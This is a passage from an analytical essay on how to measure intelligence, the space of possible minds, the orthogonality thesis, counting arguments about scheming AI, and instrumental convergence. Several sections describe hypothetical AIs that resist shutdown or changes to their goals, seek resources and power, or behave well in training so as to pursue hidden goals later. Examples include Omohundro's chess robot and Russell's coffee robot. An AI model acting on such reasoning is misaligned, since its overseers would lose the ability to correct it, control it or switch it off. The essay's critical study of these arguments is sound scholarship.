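We can't avoid choosing weights by weighting everything equally. David Wolpert and William Macready's "no free lunch" theorems show that all methods do equally well on average across all possible problems. For example, if every sequence of zeros and ones is equally likely, the next digit is a zero half the time whatever came before, so every way of guessing is right half the time. Legg and Hutter correctly answer that the theorems don't apply to their measure, because it weights environments unequally. But this means that one agent counts as more intelligent than another only because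 the weights are unequal, and with equal weights the A-specialist and the B-specialist would tie.

### Chollet's case for a human standard

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, takes the opposite approach in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argues that intelligence can be measured only relative to a stated range of tasks, which he calls a scope, and that for now the scope should be human tasks.

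François Chollet's "On the Measure of Intelligence" defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills over a given range of tasks. The measure has to allow for the system's *priors* (the knowledge it starts with), its experience, and how much the test differs from anything it has prepared for. If two systems start with the same knowledge and get the same practice, the one that ends up more skilful is the more intelligent.

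Chollet argues that skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce it with built-in knowledge or enough training data. OpenAI Five, a program that played the video game Dota 2, beat top players after 45,000 years' worth of play, but within days of its public release, ordinary players had found ways to beat it reliably. When a person plays chess well, we can infer general ability, because nobody is born knowing chess, so the person must have learned it. We can't make the same inference about a machine that acquired the skill in another way.

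Chollet compares intelligence to physical fitness. People who run well also tend to swim well, so it makes sense to call someone fit in general. But the fittest person alive could not survive on Venus. Human thinking has similar limits. People are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but they do worse than a very simple rule of thumb at finding the longest one. They can mentally rotate shapes in two or three dimensions but not in four.

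Chollet concludes that an anthropocentric frame of reference "is not only legitimate, it is necessary". The results about reference machines and free lunches support his view that a measure needs a scope, but they don't show that the scope has to be human. An engineer could choose the tasks of a warehouse robot, and a biologist could choose those of a bat. Chollet chooses humans for a practical reason, which is that he thinks human tasks are the only ones we can properly assess at present. He also says he isn't offering the one true definition. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) is favorable to his definition but questions whether it captures everything people mean by "intelligence".

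Using humans as the standard for intelligence is a mistake when people don't notice they are doing it or when they draw conclusions the standard doesn't support. Chollet states his standard openly and claims to measure only human-like intelligence. It would be a mistake to treat a low score on his test as evidence that a system has no intelligence of any kind.

### What the ARC scores show

Chollet's test is the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The puzzles avoid language and learned symbols such as arrows. They assume only what psychologists think infants start with, which is an understanding that objects hold together and persist and that some things pursue goals, along with simple ideas of number and space. Chollet notes that other animals,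 especially primates, share much of this knowledge, so the standard is less specific to humans than it sounds.

The early results illustrate his warning about skill. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the winner of the first competition in 2020 solved about 20% of the puzzles by trying huge numbers of combinations of hand-written operations. In 2024 a system reached 53.5% by continuing to train during the test. The organisers then released a harder version, ARC-AGI-2. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) reports that they kept tasks that at least two people had solved within two attempts. The winning entry in 2025 scored 24%.

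ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the grid puzzles of earlier versions with small interactive worlds in which the player has to discover the goal. A high score would show that AI systems can handle unfamiliar tasks of this kind, but it would be much weaker evidence that they think as people do.

A score can depend on the software around a model as well as on the model itself, in which case it measures the combination. Systems can also reach similar scores at very different costs, and *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) finds differences in efficiency of more than a thousandfold.

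Chollet wrote in 2019 that his test should not be used on systems with more built-in knowledge than it assumes. This is a problem for testing language models, which have learned from more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that ARC-AGI-3 was meant to compare how efficiently people and machines use their actions. That comparison is closer to Chollet's definition of intelligence than a count of right answers, but it leaves out what the model learned before the game began.

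The choice of puzzles also limits what a low score can show. ARC's designers look for tasks that are "easy for humans, hard for AI". People would score badly on a test made of tasks that are easy for AI and hard for humans, such as multiplying ten-digit numbers. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) adds that ARC may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle instead of general intelligence. To find out whether a system solves the puzzles as humans do, researchers would have to compare its mistakes and its path to the answer with people's.

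### A common scale or a profile of abilities

The computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo has spent much of his career looking for a scale that would cover people, animals and machines. In his C-Test, from the late 1990s, people continue sequences of letters, as Legg and Hutter describe. The sequence a, d, g, j continues with m and has a complexity of 9. A harder one, a, a, z, c, y, e, x, continues with g and has a complexity of 12, because it interleaves two simpler sequences. He calculated complexity from the length and running time of the programs that generate the sequences, so a question's difficulty did not depend on how many people got it wrong. Each question also has one answer that is much simpler than the alternatives, which makes the choice of reference machine matter less.

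The questions still assume that the test-taker knows the alphabet. They could be rewritten for another species, but it is hard to ensure that the new version is equally difficult. Rats, for example, learn some relationships much more easily by smell than through their other senses. An animal also has to work out from rewards what the task is, so it may score low only because it never understood the task. Hernández-Orallo and his colleagues faced this problem when they proposed "universal psychometrics", which would extend psychological testing to any intelligent system. The unfair tests of language models described earlier have the same problem.

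In 2021 José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues proposed separating how capable a system is from how general it is. Suppose one system solves every easy task and no hard ones, while another solves both easy and hard tasks but only in one subject. Even if they solve the same number of tasks, the first is more general. The distinction is useful, but it requires ranking tasks by difficulty. If we use human success rates, the scale is centered on humans again, and if we use program length, we have to choose a reference machine.

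One could instead treat intelligence as a set of separable abilities, without a single overall score. Psychologists have good reason to use such a score for people, because those who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. This correlation need not hold for machines, as Deep Blue showed. Memory and arithmetic once seemed to be hallmarks of human intelligence, but they are trivial for a computer.

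A profile of abilities would describe the A-specialist as good at A and the B-specialist as good at B, whichever reference machine we chose. People would still have to decide which abilities to list, and Chollet warns that psychologists' lists may be too anthropocentric to use for machines. A profile would also leave many pairs of minds unranked. If one system does at least as well as another on every task in a limited set, and better on some, we can call it better at those tasks without weighting them. But Leike and Hutter prove that this never happens across all computable environments, because for every agent there is an environment that rewards it and punishes its rival. We therefore have to say which tasks we mean when we call an alien or a machine more intelligent than we are. Unless it is at least as good as us at all of them, we also have to say how much each one matters.

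## The space of possible minds

Minds differ in much more than intelligence. In 1984 the British philosopher Aaron Sloman published *The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds*, an essay on the task of describing all the ways minds could differ, and later writers took up his phrase. One was Murray Shanahan, an AI researcher at Imperial College London, in *The Space of Possible Minds* (2018). In his account, the space contains the minds that have arisen on Earth, extraterrestrial minds, minds that could have evolved but never did, and every kind of AI that anyone might build.

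The space of possible minds is very large on any account. Yampolskiy (2014) treats all minds as software and argues in *The Universe of Minds* that there are infinitely many. But any program can be made longer by adding a line it never uses, and the result would hardly be a different mind, so this conclusion is less informative than it seems.

Yudkowsky's *The Design Space of Minds-In-General* (2008) maps the space with all humans in a tiny dot, because members of a sexually reproducing species can't differ very much. Around the dot are minds smarter than ours that we would still recognise as people, then whatever those minds might grow into, and then everything else. Yudkowsky thinks two AI designs might resemble each other less than a person resembles a petunia, since people and petunias at least share ATP synthase, a molecular machine that has hardly changed in two billion years. One reader,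 Phil Goetz, accepted that the space is vast but rejected the argument from a shared part. He argued that sharing the word "the" with an English restaurant menu doesn't make *Hamlet* more like the menu than like a play in another language.

Yudkowsky also argues that we should resist saying that all minds do something or that none do. He considers only the minds that someone could specify in a trillion bits or fewer. A claim about all of them has about 2^1,000,000,000,000 chances to be false, and a claim that at least one of them has some property has as many chances to be true. This is a good warning, but some universal claims are still justified. If physicists are right about the speed of light, for example, no mind can send a signal faster than that. The argument also gives us no reason to expect a very strange mind, only to think that one is possible.

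Bostrom compares the political philosopher Hannah Arendt with the comedian Benny Hill. Their personalities seem vastly different to us because we judge by the range of human personalities. But their brains are similar enough that we might not be able to tell whose was whose, even if we examined them side by side under a microscope. Even an alien that evolved in a society, and so resented free-riders or worried about its reputation, might be closer to them than an AI would be.

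Whether two minds are near or far apart depends on what we compare. Arendt and Hill are close in brain anatomy but far apart in their suitability for slapstick. Bostrom concedes in a footnote that seemingly small differences can have large effects.

*Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (Shanahan, 2025) contains a diagram with two dimensions, likeness to humans and capacity for consciousness. A brick scores low on both. Language models are hard to place because they use language much as we do but have no body and share no ancestry with us. Shanahan considers them more exotic than a bee or an octopus. He leaves the corner for highly conscious beings utterly unlike us empty and calls it the "void of inscrutability", because he thinks our concept of consciousness can't apply to something whose behaviour makes no sense to us. Someone who thinks a being could be conscious even if we could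 never recognise it would not leave that corner empty. Shanahan calls the diagram philosophically problematic and says its purpose is purely rhetorical.

### Intelligence and goals

Bostrom pictures a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other. According to his orthogonality thesis, almost every point is a possible agent. He allows a few exceptions. A very unintelligent system might not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent one with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

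He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. A chess program illustrates why this skill could serve almost any goal. It searches through possible moves and scores the positions they lead to. If a programmer reverses the scores, the same search will look for ways to lose.

One objection to the thesis is that a sufficiently intelligent agent would acquire certain beliefs, perhaps about what is good, that would change what it wanted. David Hume's theory of motivation would answer this objection, because Hume thought that beliefs never lead to action without a desire. Hume's theory is controversial, but Bostrom argues that the thesis doesn't need it. Even if some beliefs can motivate by themselves, an agent might have other desires strong enough to override them, or it might be extremely intelligent without ever acquiring those beliefs. Engineers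 might also build a powerful system so alien that nothing in it corresponds to a belief or a desire, and still make it pursue whatever goal they chose. Only one of these suggestions has to work, because the thesis is only about what is possible.

In a case that tests the thesis, the philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about pain in the ordinary way, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. On Monday he would choose agony the next day over a slight ache on Wednesday. When Tuesday comes, he minds the agony as much as anyone would.

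Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that and claims only that the man could still be intelligent. The man would have to plan well to get what he wants. On Monday he can foresee that he will try to escape on Tuesday, so he should pay someone to lock the doors. A programmer could give a scheduling program the same indifference by making it ignore any drawback that falls on a future Tuesday, and it might be excellent at scheduling in every other respect.

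Moral realists, who believe that there are objective moral facts, might say that anyone who fully understood those facts would be moved to act on them. Bostrom replies that understanding them might require some faculty besides means-ends reasoning, and that an agent could plan superbly without that faculty. This reply works because he defines intelligence narrowly. An agent can predict what people will do by knowing what they believe about right and wrong, just as an atheist can predict who will be in church on Sunday. So a realist can't widen the definition by arguing that morality influences what people do and must therefore be understood to predict them well.

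Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon, writing in the philosophy journal *Ratio*, object to the use of the orthogonality thesis in the standard argument that AI could destroy humanity. The argument, as they reconstruct it, has two premises. The first is that superintelligence is possible and would be out of human control, and the second is the orthogonality thesis, which allows a superintelligence to have a goal incompatible with our survival. They argue that "intelligence" means something different in each premise. Getting out of human control would take general intelligence, which includes the ability to reflect on one's goals, while the orthogonality thesis is only about instrumental intelligence. If they are right, the argument is invalid, though they add that AI might still be dangerous for other reasons.

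One argument uses the example of a machine whose goal is to win at Go. If the machine could work out that bribing its opponent would help, it could presumably also work out that some things matter more than Go.

The thesis allows the machine to consider that thought. But if the machine judges every option by whether it helps to win at Go, it will judge caring about something else the same way and find no reason to choose it. Another reply is that instrumental intelligence might be enough to escape human control, because persuading people and acquiring resources are means to ends. "Intelligence" would then have one meaning throughout the argument, and the argument would be valid.

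These replies work well for a machine that, like the chess program, scores outcomes in a fixed way. But some minds might revise their goals as they think, as people sometimes do. For such minds, Müller and Cannon are right to ask where reflection would lead. The answer depends on how the particular mind works, so it doesn't follow from the orthogonality thesis.

### From a large space to a probability

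The size of a region in the space of possible minds doesn't determine how likely a new mind is to be in it. Even if human minds fill only a tiny region, a new mind could still be likely to fall inside it. Most of the Earth's surface is water, yet almost every new house is on land, because builders don't choose sites at random. We can get probabilities from the space of minds only if we have a *measure*, a rule that assigns a probability to each region.

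Suppose we know nothing about a new mind and want to know how likely it is to have a human-like final goal. We could divide goals into "human-like" and "other", and give each a probability of 1/2. Or we could list a thousand equally likely kinds of goal, including counting sand, calculating pi and making paperclips, with "human-like" as one of them. The probability of a human-like goal would then be 1/1,000. We could also divide the human-like goals into 999 kinds, such as protecting one's children and winning admiration, and put everything else into a single kind. The probability would then be 999/1,000, though we would have learned nothing new about the mind.

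All three answers follow the principle of indifference, the rule that we should give each possibility the same probability if we have no reason to favour any of them. We can't use the principle to decide which answer is right, because it doesn't specify how to divide up the possibilities.

Dividing the possibilities as finely as possible and treating each as equally likely doesn't solve the problem. The AI researchers Belrose and Pope (2024) point out in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that a falling die turns through every possible angle. If it were equally likely to come to rest at any of them, dice would often balance on an edge or a corner. They land on each face a sixth of the time because people design them to.

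A continuous quantity can always be divided more finely, and different ways of spreading probability evenly over it give different answers. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox. In the paradox, an equilateral triangle sits inside a circle with its corners on the circle, and someone draws a random chord, a straight line joining two points on the circle. The probability that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle depends on how the chord is chosen, even when each method spreads probability evenly.

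- If we choose the two ends at random, we can turn the triangle so that one end is at a corner. The chord is longer than a side if its other end falls on the third of the circle between the other two corners, so the probability is 1/3.
- If we choose a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at right angles, the chord is longer when the point is in the half nearer the centre. The probability is 1/2.
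- If we choose the chord's midpoint at random from the whole disc, the chord is longer when the midpoint lies in a smaller circle with half the radius. That circle has a quarter of the area, so the probability is 1/4.

Each method of drawing a chord makes its own set of possibilities equally likely. Like "a random chord", "a random mind" has no definite meaning until we know how it will be produced.

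### Counting arguments about AI goals

A counting argument is an inference that an outcome is likely because there are more ways for it to happen. Belrose and Pope criticise one by the researcher Joe Carlsmith about *schemers*, AI systems that behave well during training in order to pursue another goal later. In Carlsmith's argument, a schemer could have almost any long-term goal, because behaving well for now would help it achieve that goal later, whereas a system that isn't scheming needs fairly specific goals to do well in training. On this reasoning there are "more" possible schemers, so other things being equal, we should expect training to produce one.

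Belrose and Pope reply with a parody about arithmetic. Researchers trained a neural network, the kind of program that underlies language models, to add numbers of up to four digits, using 992 of the 100 million possible pairs. A network that gets those 992 right could still give any of 19,999 answers to each of the other pairs. The number of ways to answer all of them has more than 430 million digits, and only one way is completely correct. If counting were a good guide, the network should have failed on almost every new sum, but it learned to do sums it had not seen.

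Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained neural networks to fail on new examples by rewarding them for doing badly. In one comparison, these networks were almost perfect on the training examples but scored below 53% on new ones, where guessing would score 50%. Ordinary training produced a network that scored 98.5%, even though the bad networks had similar internal settings. So bad outcomes can be numerous and close to good ones without being likely.

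Belrose and Pope conclude from this that the probability of spontaneous scheming is perhaps 0.1% or less. The parody doesn't support such a low figure. If counting can't predict what training produces, rejecting a counting argument leaves us without a probability, and a low one needs its own evidence. They offer some, but only briefly. For example, they say that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change gradually, whereas a schemer would have to change its behaviour suddenly when it noticed a chance to escape.

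In the discussion of the essay, critics defended counting a network's parameter settings instead of the functions they produce. Many more settings produce a given simple function than a given complicated one, so by this count we should expect networks to learn addition, as they do. One critic argued that this kind of counting still favours schemers, because "pursue some goal", with the goal left to chance, is a shorter specification than one that spells out helpfulness. This argument gives more weight to whatever has a shorter description, as Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence does, and it has the same problem, because the length of a description depends on the language used.

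Another participant asked what the counting adds once we have the weights. Suppose a biased coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses. Almost all the possible guesses about its bias are wrong, but we can still be confident that its chance of landing heads is close to 0.6.

Goals may also not be the right things to count. The philosopher Michael Huemer suggests applying the principle of indifference only to whatever is most fundamental in explaining the outcome. This might justify counting goals if an AI had a separate "slot" for its goal, as the chess program has a scoring rule. Belrose and Pope think training is unlikely to produce such a slot, because a system that can pursue any goal has to keep a lot of knowledge that is useless for its present one. They see talk of goals as a way of summarising behaviour. A frog snaps at flies, which are also small black dots, and they doubt there is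 a precise fact about which of the two it is aiming at. If they are right, counting an AI's possible goals means counting our descriptions of it. The orthogonality thesis could still be true, since someone might be able to build a system with a goal slot even if ordinary training never produces one.

The dispute continued in the comments on the 2026 essay *Counting Arguments in AI Safety*. A defender of counting arguments said that friendly minds are a tiny fraction of the space on almost any reasonable measure, and that only a measure containing a lot of very specific information would make them likely. A reply used an analogy with biology. Of all the DNA sequences that could produce something at least as intelligent as a mouse, hardly any would produce legs, yet legs are common among intelligent animals because natural selection favoured them.

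The analogy shows that a selection process can make a rare feature common, but it doesn't show that AI will be friendly. People disagree about whether AI training makes friendliness common in this way. The essay accepts that counting arguments give some evidence, but argues that they give less the further they are from how developers train AI systems. That seems right, because training supplies a great deal of specific information, much of it from human writing, and it would be odd to ignore that information when estimating the result.

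A probability for a new mind therefore has to start with the ways in which it might come about. Suppose that half of all new artificial minds come from training on human writing and half from programmers who write in a goal explicitly. Suppose also that 60% of the first group and 2% of the second have human-like goals. The probability that a new mind has human-like goals is then

0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.31.

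These figures are invented, and finding the real ones would take research on each process. But the number of possible goals isn't part of the calculation, so making the space a million times larger would change the answer only if it also changed what the processes produce.

Some of that research is possible now. Langosco and colleagues trained a program to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand edge of the level, and the program learned to go right rather than to seek the coin. This goal was wrong, but it was closely related to the right goal and to the training examples, which we would not expect if it had been drawn at random. Putting the coin in random places in a couple of per cent of the training rounds was enough to correct the problem. We can't learn from a simple game what a superintelligence would want, but the result is evidence about how training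 selects goals.

Larger claims need the same kind of evidence. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares predict that AI systems trained by methods like today's will have preferences very different from ours. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* objects that Yudkowsky and Soares don't present a theory that data could refute. The size of the space of possible minds can't substitute for such a theory, but it is a reason not to assume that these systems will share our preferences.

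### Three routes to prediction

Bostrom argues that even if the orthogonality thesis is true, we could predict something about a superintelligence from its designers' intentions, from what it inherits from a human brain, or from convergent instrumental goals. We could use the designers' intentions even before the machine exists, if we know who will build it and what they will want. But designers don't always succeed, and someone who knew only that the video-game program was supposed to collect coins would have predicted the wrong behaviour.

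Predicting a mind's motives from what it inherited from humans applies most directly to a whole brain emulation, a detailed computer copy of a particular person's brain. Language models also take a great deal from people, but through text, and it is less clear whether they acquire human motives this way.

Unlike both of these routes, reasoning from convergent instrumental goals doesn't use knowledge of the generating process. Bostrom expects it to work better for more intelligent agents, because they are more likely to recognise what would help them. This makes it attractive for reasoning about aliens and machines that nobody has built. But he states the idea in terms of "a wide range" of final goals, and how wide a range is depends on how we measure the space. An instrumental goal might serve 999 of our thousand kinds of final goal, but we could infer nothing from that about a mind whose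 generating process always produces the remaining kind.

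## The argument that most goals require survival and resources

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Omohundro argued that an AI with a harmless goal could still do harm, because some means are useful for almost any goal. Four years later, Bostrom restated the idea more carefully and called it the instrumental convergence thesis. Many arguments about what a superintelligent machine would do start from these two papers.

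### Omohundro's chess robot

Omohundro assumes that an intelligent system takes the actions most likely to achieve its goal, however its engineers built it. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk on the paper, he describes a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot can't play chess while it is off, so if it can foresee this, it will try to stop anyone from switching it off. It will also try to get more computers if they would help it play, and its goal gives it no reason to avoid hurting people. Omohundro compares it to "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

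Omohundro also uses economics to explain why a self-improving machine would have one consistent goal to protect. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis could drive round in circles, using up fuel and time, and never end up better off by their own standards. According to a theorem in economics, an agent that nobody can exploit through such inconsistencies behaves as if it maximised expected utility. Evolution and markets remove only the inconsistencies that competitors already exploit, but a machine that can rewrite its own software could look for all of them. Omohundro therefore expects self-improving machines to become consistent maximisers and to guard the part of themselves that encodes their goals.

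Bostrom objects that an agent with inconsistent beliefs is sure to lose money only if a clever bookmaker offers it the right series of bets. If the agent never bets, or doesn't expect to meet such a bookmaker, removing the inconsistencies may not be worth the effort. Omohundro himself says that a machine will remove them only if doing so doesn't take too many resources. So the economic argument shows what a machine could gain from being consistent, but not that any particular machine will become so.

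Bostrom's own argument doesn't depend on perfect consistency. It has five steps:

1. An agent has a final goal, which could be almost anything.
2. A few things, such as staying in existence, would make the agent more likely to achieve its goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
3. The more intelligent the agent is, the more likely it is to recognise this.
4. An agent that recognises that something would help is likely to pursue it.
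5. So many intelligent agents are likely to pursue these same few things.

Omohundro called these tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom objected that the word suggests a felt urge. This matters for the fourth step because an agent has to weigh a useful means against everything else it could do, whereas an urge would push it towards something regardless of the alternatives.

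### Five convergent goals and their exceptions

Bostrom's first example is self-preservation. If an agent's goal lies partly in the future, the agent can usually do more to achieve it if it still exists then. It doesn't have to value survival for its own sake, as people usually do. It may not need to protect the machine it runs on, because software that can copy itself loses little when one copy stops. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, accepts that the reasoning fails for a few perverse goals, such as an agent's goal of turning itself off.

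For software of this kind, Bostrom thinks that keeping the same final goal matters more than keeping the same body. If programmers plan to make the sand-counting AI count shells instead, less sand will get counted, so the AI has a reason to prevent the change. But he lists several situations in which an agent might change its own goals:

- Others may refuse to make deals with an agent they can't trust. It could then adopt keeping its promises as a final goal and let them verify that it had done so.
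- Others may want it to have different goals. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) suggests that a very poor machine might accept payment for adding the promotion of a marketer's products to its goals.
- It may have a goal about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate.
- Part of its goal may take up more storage than it is worth.

People also change their goals on purpose. Someone who doesn't much like children may decide to have one, expecting to love the child for its own sake.

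Cognitive improvement helps an agent make better decisions, but it uses resources, and an agent with reliable experts to consult may not need it. Bostrom's example is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain. He expects the incentive to improve cognition to be strongest for an agent that has an almost unlimited goal and a chance to become the first superintelligence, since it might then shape the whole future.

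Better technology lets an agent get more of what it values from the same materials. But the weavers who opposed mechanical looms may have been right about their own interests, even though the looms made cloth more efficiently. Bostrom concludes that "better" has to mean better for a particular agent in its circumstances. This makes the claim that agents will want better technology easier to defend but less informative, because we can't tell which technology an agent would want without knowing something about its goals.

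The last item on the list is resources. People often accumulate wealth to gain status or friends, but Bostrom argues that a machine without these social motives could still have reason to gather more than a modest amount, because matter and energy can be turned into computers, backups or defences. Spacecraft that copy themselves, which also appear in arguments about alien expansion, could collect these resources with very little effort. He makes exceptions for agents that lack the technology and for those whose rivals already hold everything within reach. He adds that an agent unsure whether other superintelligences exist would face strategic problems that nobody fully understands.

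Bostrom says that even an agent that only wanted to make 32 paperclips might go on acquiring resources, because it could always check its work again. He adds that this holds only if the agent has nothing better to do. Suppose it values success at 1 and has a 1% chance of having made a mistake, and that each check removes nine-tenths of the remaining risk. The first check is worth 0.009, the second 0.0009 and the third 0.00009. If checking has no downside, the agent never has a reason to stop. If each check loses the agent 0.001 of value, it checks once and stops.

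### Useful, pursued, and pursued at any price

The paperclip example shows why something can be useful without being worth pursuing. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow argues that Bostrom moves too quickly from saying that something is useful to saying that an agent would pursue it. Being a billionaire might help Gallow achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because he doesn't value the money more than the time it would take and he might fail anyway. Similarly, an AI whose only goal was to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to improve its own mind first, because that would delay the milk.

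Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, adds that an agent may pursue something without pursuing it to a catastrophic degree. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. Most people pursue some money, far fewer rob banks, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. Anyone arguing that AI would permanently disempower humanity therefore has to show that AI would accept our ruin to gain power, not only that it would find power useful or seek some.

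Some people reply that getting resources would have much smaller drawbacks for a superintelligence than for us. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who assumes that the drawbacks would be small is assuming something about the superintelligence's desires. According to the orthogonality thesis, those desires could be almost anything.

Gallow's answer works better for some drawbacks of seeking resources than for others. A machine that could earn a billion dollars in a second would lose only a second of whatever else it wanted to do. Its abilities would keep that loss small for a wide range of desires. But whether it counts cheating people as a drawback depends on what it values. Greater ability could therefore make a machine more likely to seek resources without making it more willing to ruin people to get them. Gallow and others have used formal models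 to study how often an agent with randomly chosen desires would favour such means.

Bostrom's example of an AI that values only the digits of pi avoids this problem, because such an AI gives our welfare no weight. Thorstad asks why we should expect anyone to build one. An AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would have the wrong goals but would hardly be a threat. A catastrophe requires an AI that gives far too little weight to human disempowerment, or values something else so much that it outweighs our losses.

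Thorstad tried a well-known example on GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI. He asked it to imagine being a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and then asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research. It said it would not and gave moral reasons. This is evidence that a machine needn't misunderstand us in the way the example supposes. It is much weaker evidence about what a powerful system would do, because a system can describe the right choice without making it.

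### What it means to promote a goal

Even the claim that resources are useful for almost any goal is less clear than it looks. Sharadin points out in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that it depends on what it means for an action to *promote* a goal. The natural answer is that the action makes the goal more likely to be achieved, as when opening an umbrella makes you more likely to stay dry.

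But we also need to say what we are comparing the action with. If we compare it with doing nothing, then doing nothing can never promote a goal, because it can't be more likely to succeed than itself. Yet doing nothing is sometimes the best plan, as when a job applicant will be hired unless they pester the department. Sharadin considers several other comparisons and finds problems with each. He concludes that if promoting a goal means making it more likely to be achieved, an action promotes a goal only in comparison with a particular alternative.

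Brett is more likely to get almost anything he wants by cooking and eating people than by cooking and eating poison, but that is no reason to fear him unless he has to choose between the two. Similarly, acquiring extreme resources instead of none would promote almost any goal, but an AI might rarely face that choice. The argument would be more worrying if extreme resources were better than moderate ones for almost any goal. Sharadin thinks this is false, because a dollar is as good as a million for someone who wants to buy a stick of gum right now.

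Bostrom's paperclip example suggests that Sharadin may be too quick to say that extra resources make no difference to an easy goal. If any increase in the chance of success counts, a million dollars might help slightly even with the gum, by paying for someone to search other shops in case the first has run out. The money wouldn't help if the deadline were short enough, and even when it did, the benefit may be tiny. An agent that valued anything else would often have a stronger reason to spend its time on that, so a tiny benefit would lead to extreme behaviour only in an agent with almost no competing reasons.

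Open-ended goals are harder for Sharadin to deal with, because an AI that calculates digits of pi could always use another computer. He replies that nobody has shown that most goals are open-ended. He also distinguishes having extreme resources from pursuing them, since the pursuit is harder and can fail in worse ways. He would happily have many millions of dollars but would rather not pursue them. This reply is convincing for an AI with powerful rivals, but less so for the machine Bostrom has in mind, which faces no serious opposition and can expand with little difficulty or risk.

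Sharadin also considers the view that an action promotes a goal when it makes the world more like the one the goal describes. If the goal is to count grains of sand, counting another grain does this, but buying a computer does not. However, getting a boat wouldn't promote the goal of counting sand on an island either, so the view seems to leave out ordinary means to a goal. Its defenders usually add something about probability, which brings back the problem of what to compare the action with.

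### The timing objection

In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals. An instrumentally rational agent takes suitable means to the goals it has. Suppose the sand-counting AI abandons its goal on Monday night. On Tuesday it counts no sand, but it no longer has that goal, so it isn't failing to pursue any goal it has. Southan and colleagues accept that we can also ask whether an agent chooses its goals for good reasons, but people who argue for instrumental convergence are concerned only with how it chooses means.

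One reply is that the AI still has its goal on Monday night, when it decides whether to keep it. If keeping the goal leads to 600 grains on Tuesday and abandoning it leads to none, an AI that ranks its options by the expected number of grains will keep it. This is right for an AI whose ranking includes grains it will count later, but an AI that values only the grain it is counting now has no such reason to keep its goal, and it could be just as good at choosing means.

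In an online discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, one reader suspected that the disagreement was only about words. The reader was worried about machines that care about their goals as Gandhi cared about avoiding murder, and would presumably refuse to change them just as he would refuse to become a murderer. The paper's defence was that its claim was narrower. It leaves open that an AI might protect its goals for other reasons, including that people built it to care about the future. If so, knowing that an AI is good at choosing means isn't enough to predict that it will protect its goals. We also need to know how it evaluates a future in which those goals have changed.

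### Plans and planners

Some people who expect AI to be disastrous think the danger comes from extremely hard tasks themselves, whether or not the planner is hostile. They ask us to imagine all the plans that would succeed at, for example, making a working computer copy of a human brain. They think that carrying out one of these plans, chosen at random with a preference for shorter ones, would very probably kill everyone.

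Bostrom claims that the same means would serve most goals, whereas this claim is that most successful plans for a single hard goal are dangerous. Critics reply that both claims depend on the AI's psychology, meaning everything that affects how it chooses its next action. Suppose that 1,000 plans would work and 990 of them are deadly. A planner that chooses among them at random will choose a deadly plan 99% of the time. A planner that rejects deadly plans will never choose one, though it may take longer to find a plan or be less likely to succeed. Whether a planner gives up some success for safety depends on its psychology, even though the world determines how much it would have to give up. The assumption that it chooses at random is also an assumption about its psychology, and needs as much justification as any other.

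Defenders of the claim offer an analogy from physics. If you close a door between two connected containers of gas, about half the gas will be on each side, because hardly any arrangements of the particles have many more on one side than on the other. This is a good explanation even though a fast enough machine could, in principle, track the particles and operate the door to trap most of them on one side. The number of deadly plans might likewise explain why a real AI chose one.

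The gas explanation works because an ordinary door closes regardless of where the particles are. But developers try to make an AI's choice of plan depend on whether the plan would hurt people. So the analogy holds only if their efforts make little difference, and we can't find that out by counting plans.

### The charge of projection

Critics have also said that people who fear AI are projecting human ambition onto it. The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in 2015 that stories of AI takeover attribute the psychology of a domineering male to intelligence in general. In his view, intelligence is a means of getting what you want, and the desire to dominate others is a separate trait that evolved in certain primates. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador similarly argued that we have a survival instinct because our ancestors needed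 one, but that AI didn't evolve this way and has no such instinct unless someone builds it in.

In a 2017 essay, the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang argued that a machine that pursues one goal whatever the harm to others resembles a company that pursues growth in the same way. He thought technology entrepreneurs who feared such machines were imagining something like their own companies.

These criticisms are reasonable if someone claims that an AI would value survival or power for its own sake. But the computer scientist Stuart Russell had already argued in Scientific American that a machine needs no survival instinct to resist being switched off. In his example, a robot whose only instruction is to fetch coffee can't fetch it if it is "dead", so it has an incentive to disable its off switch.

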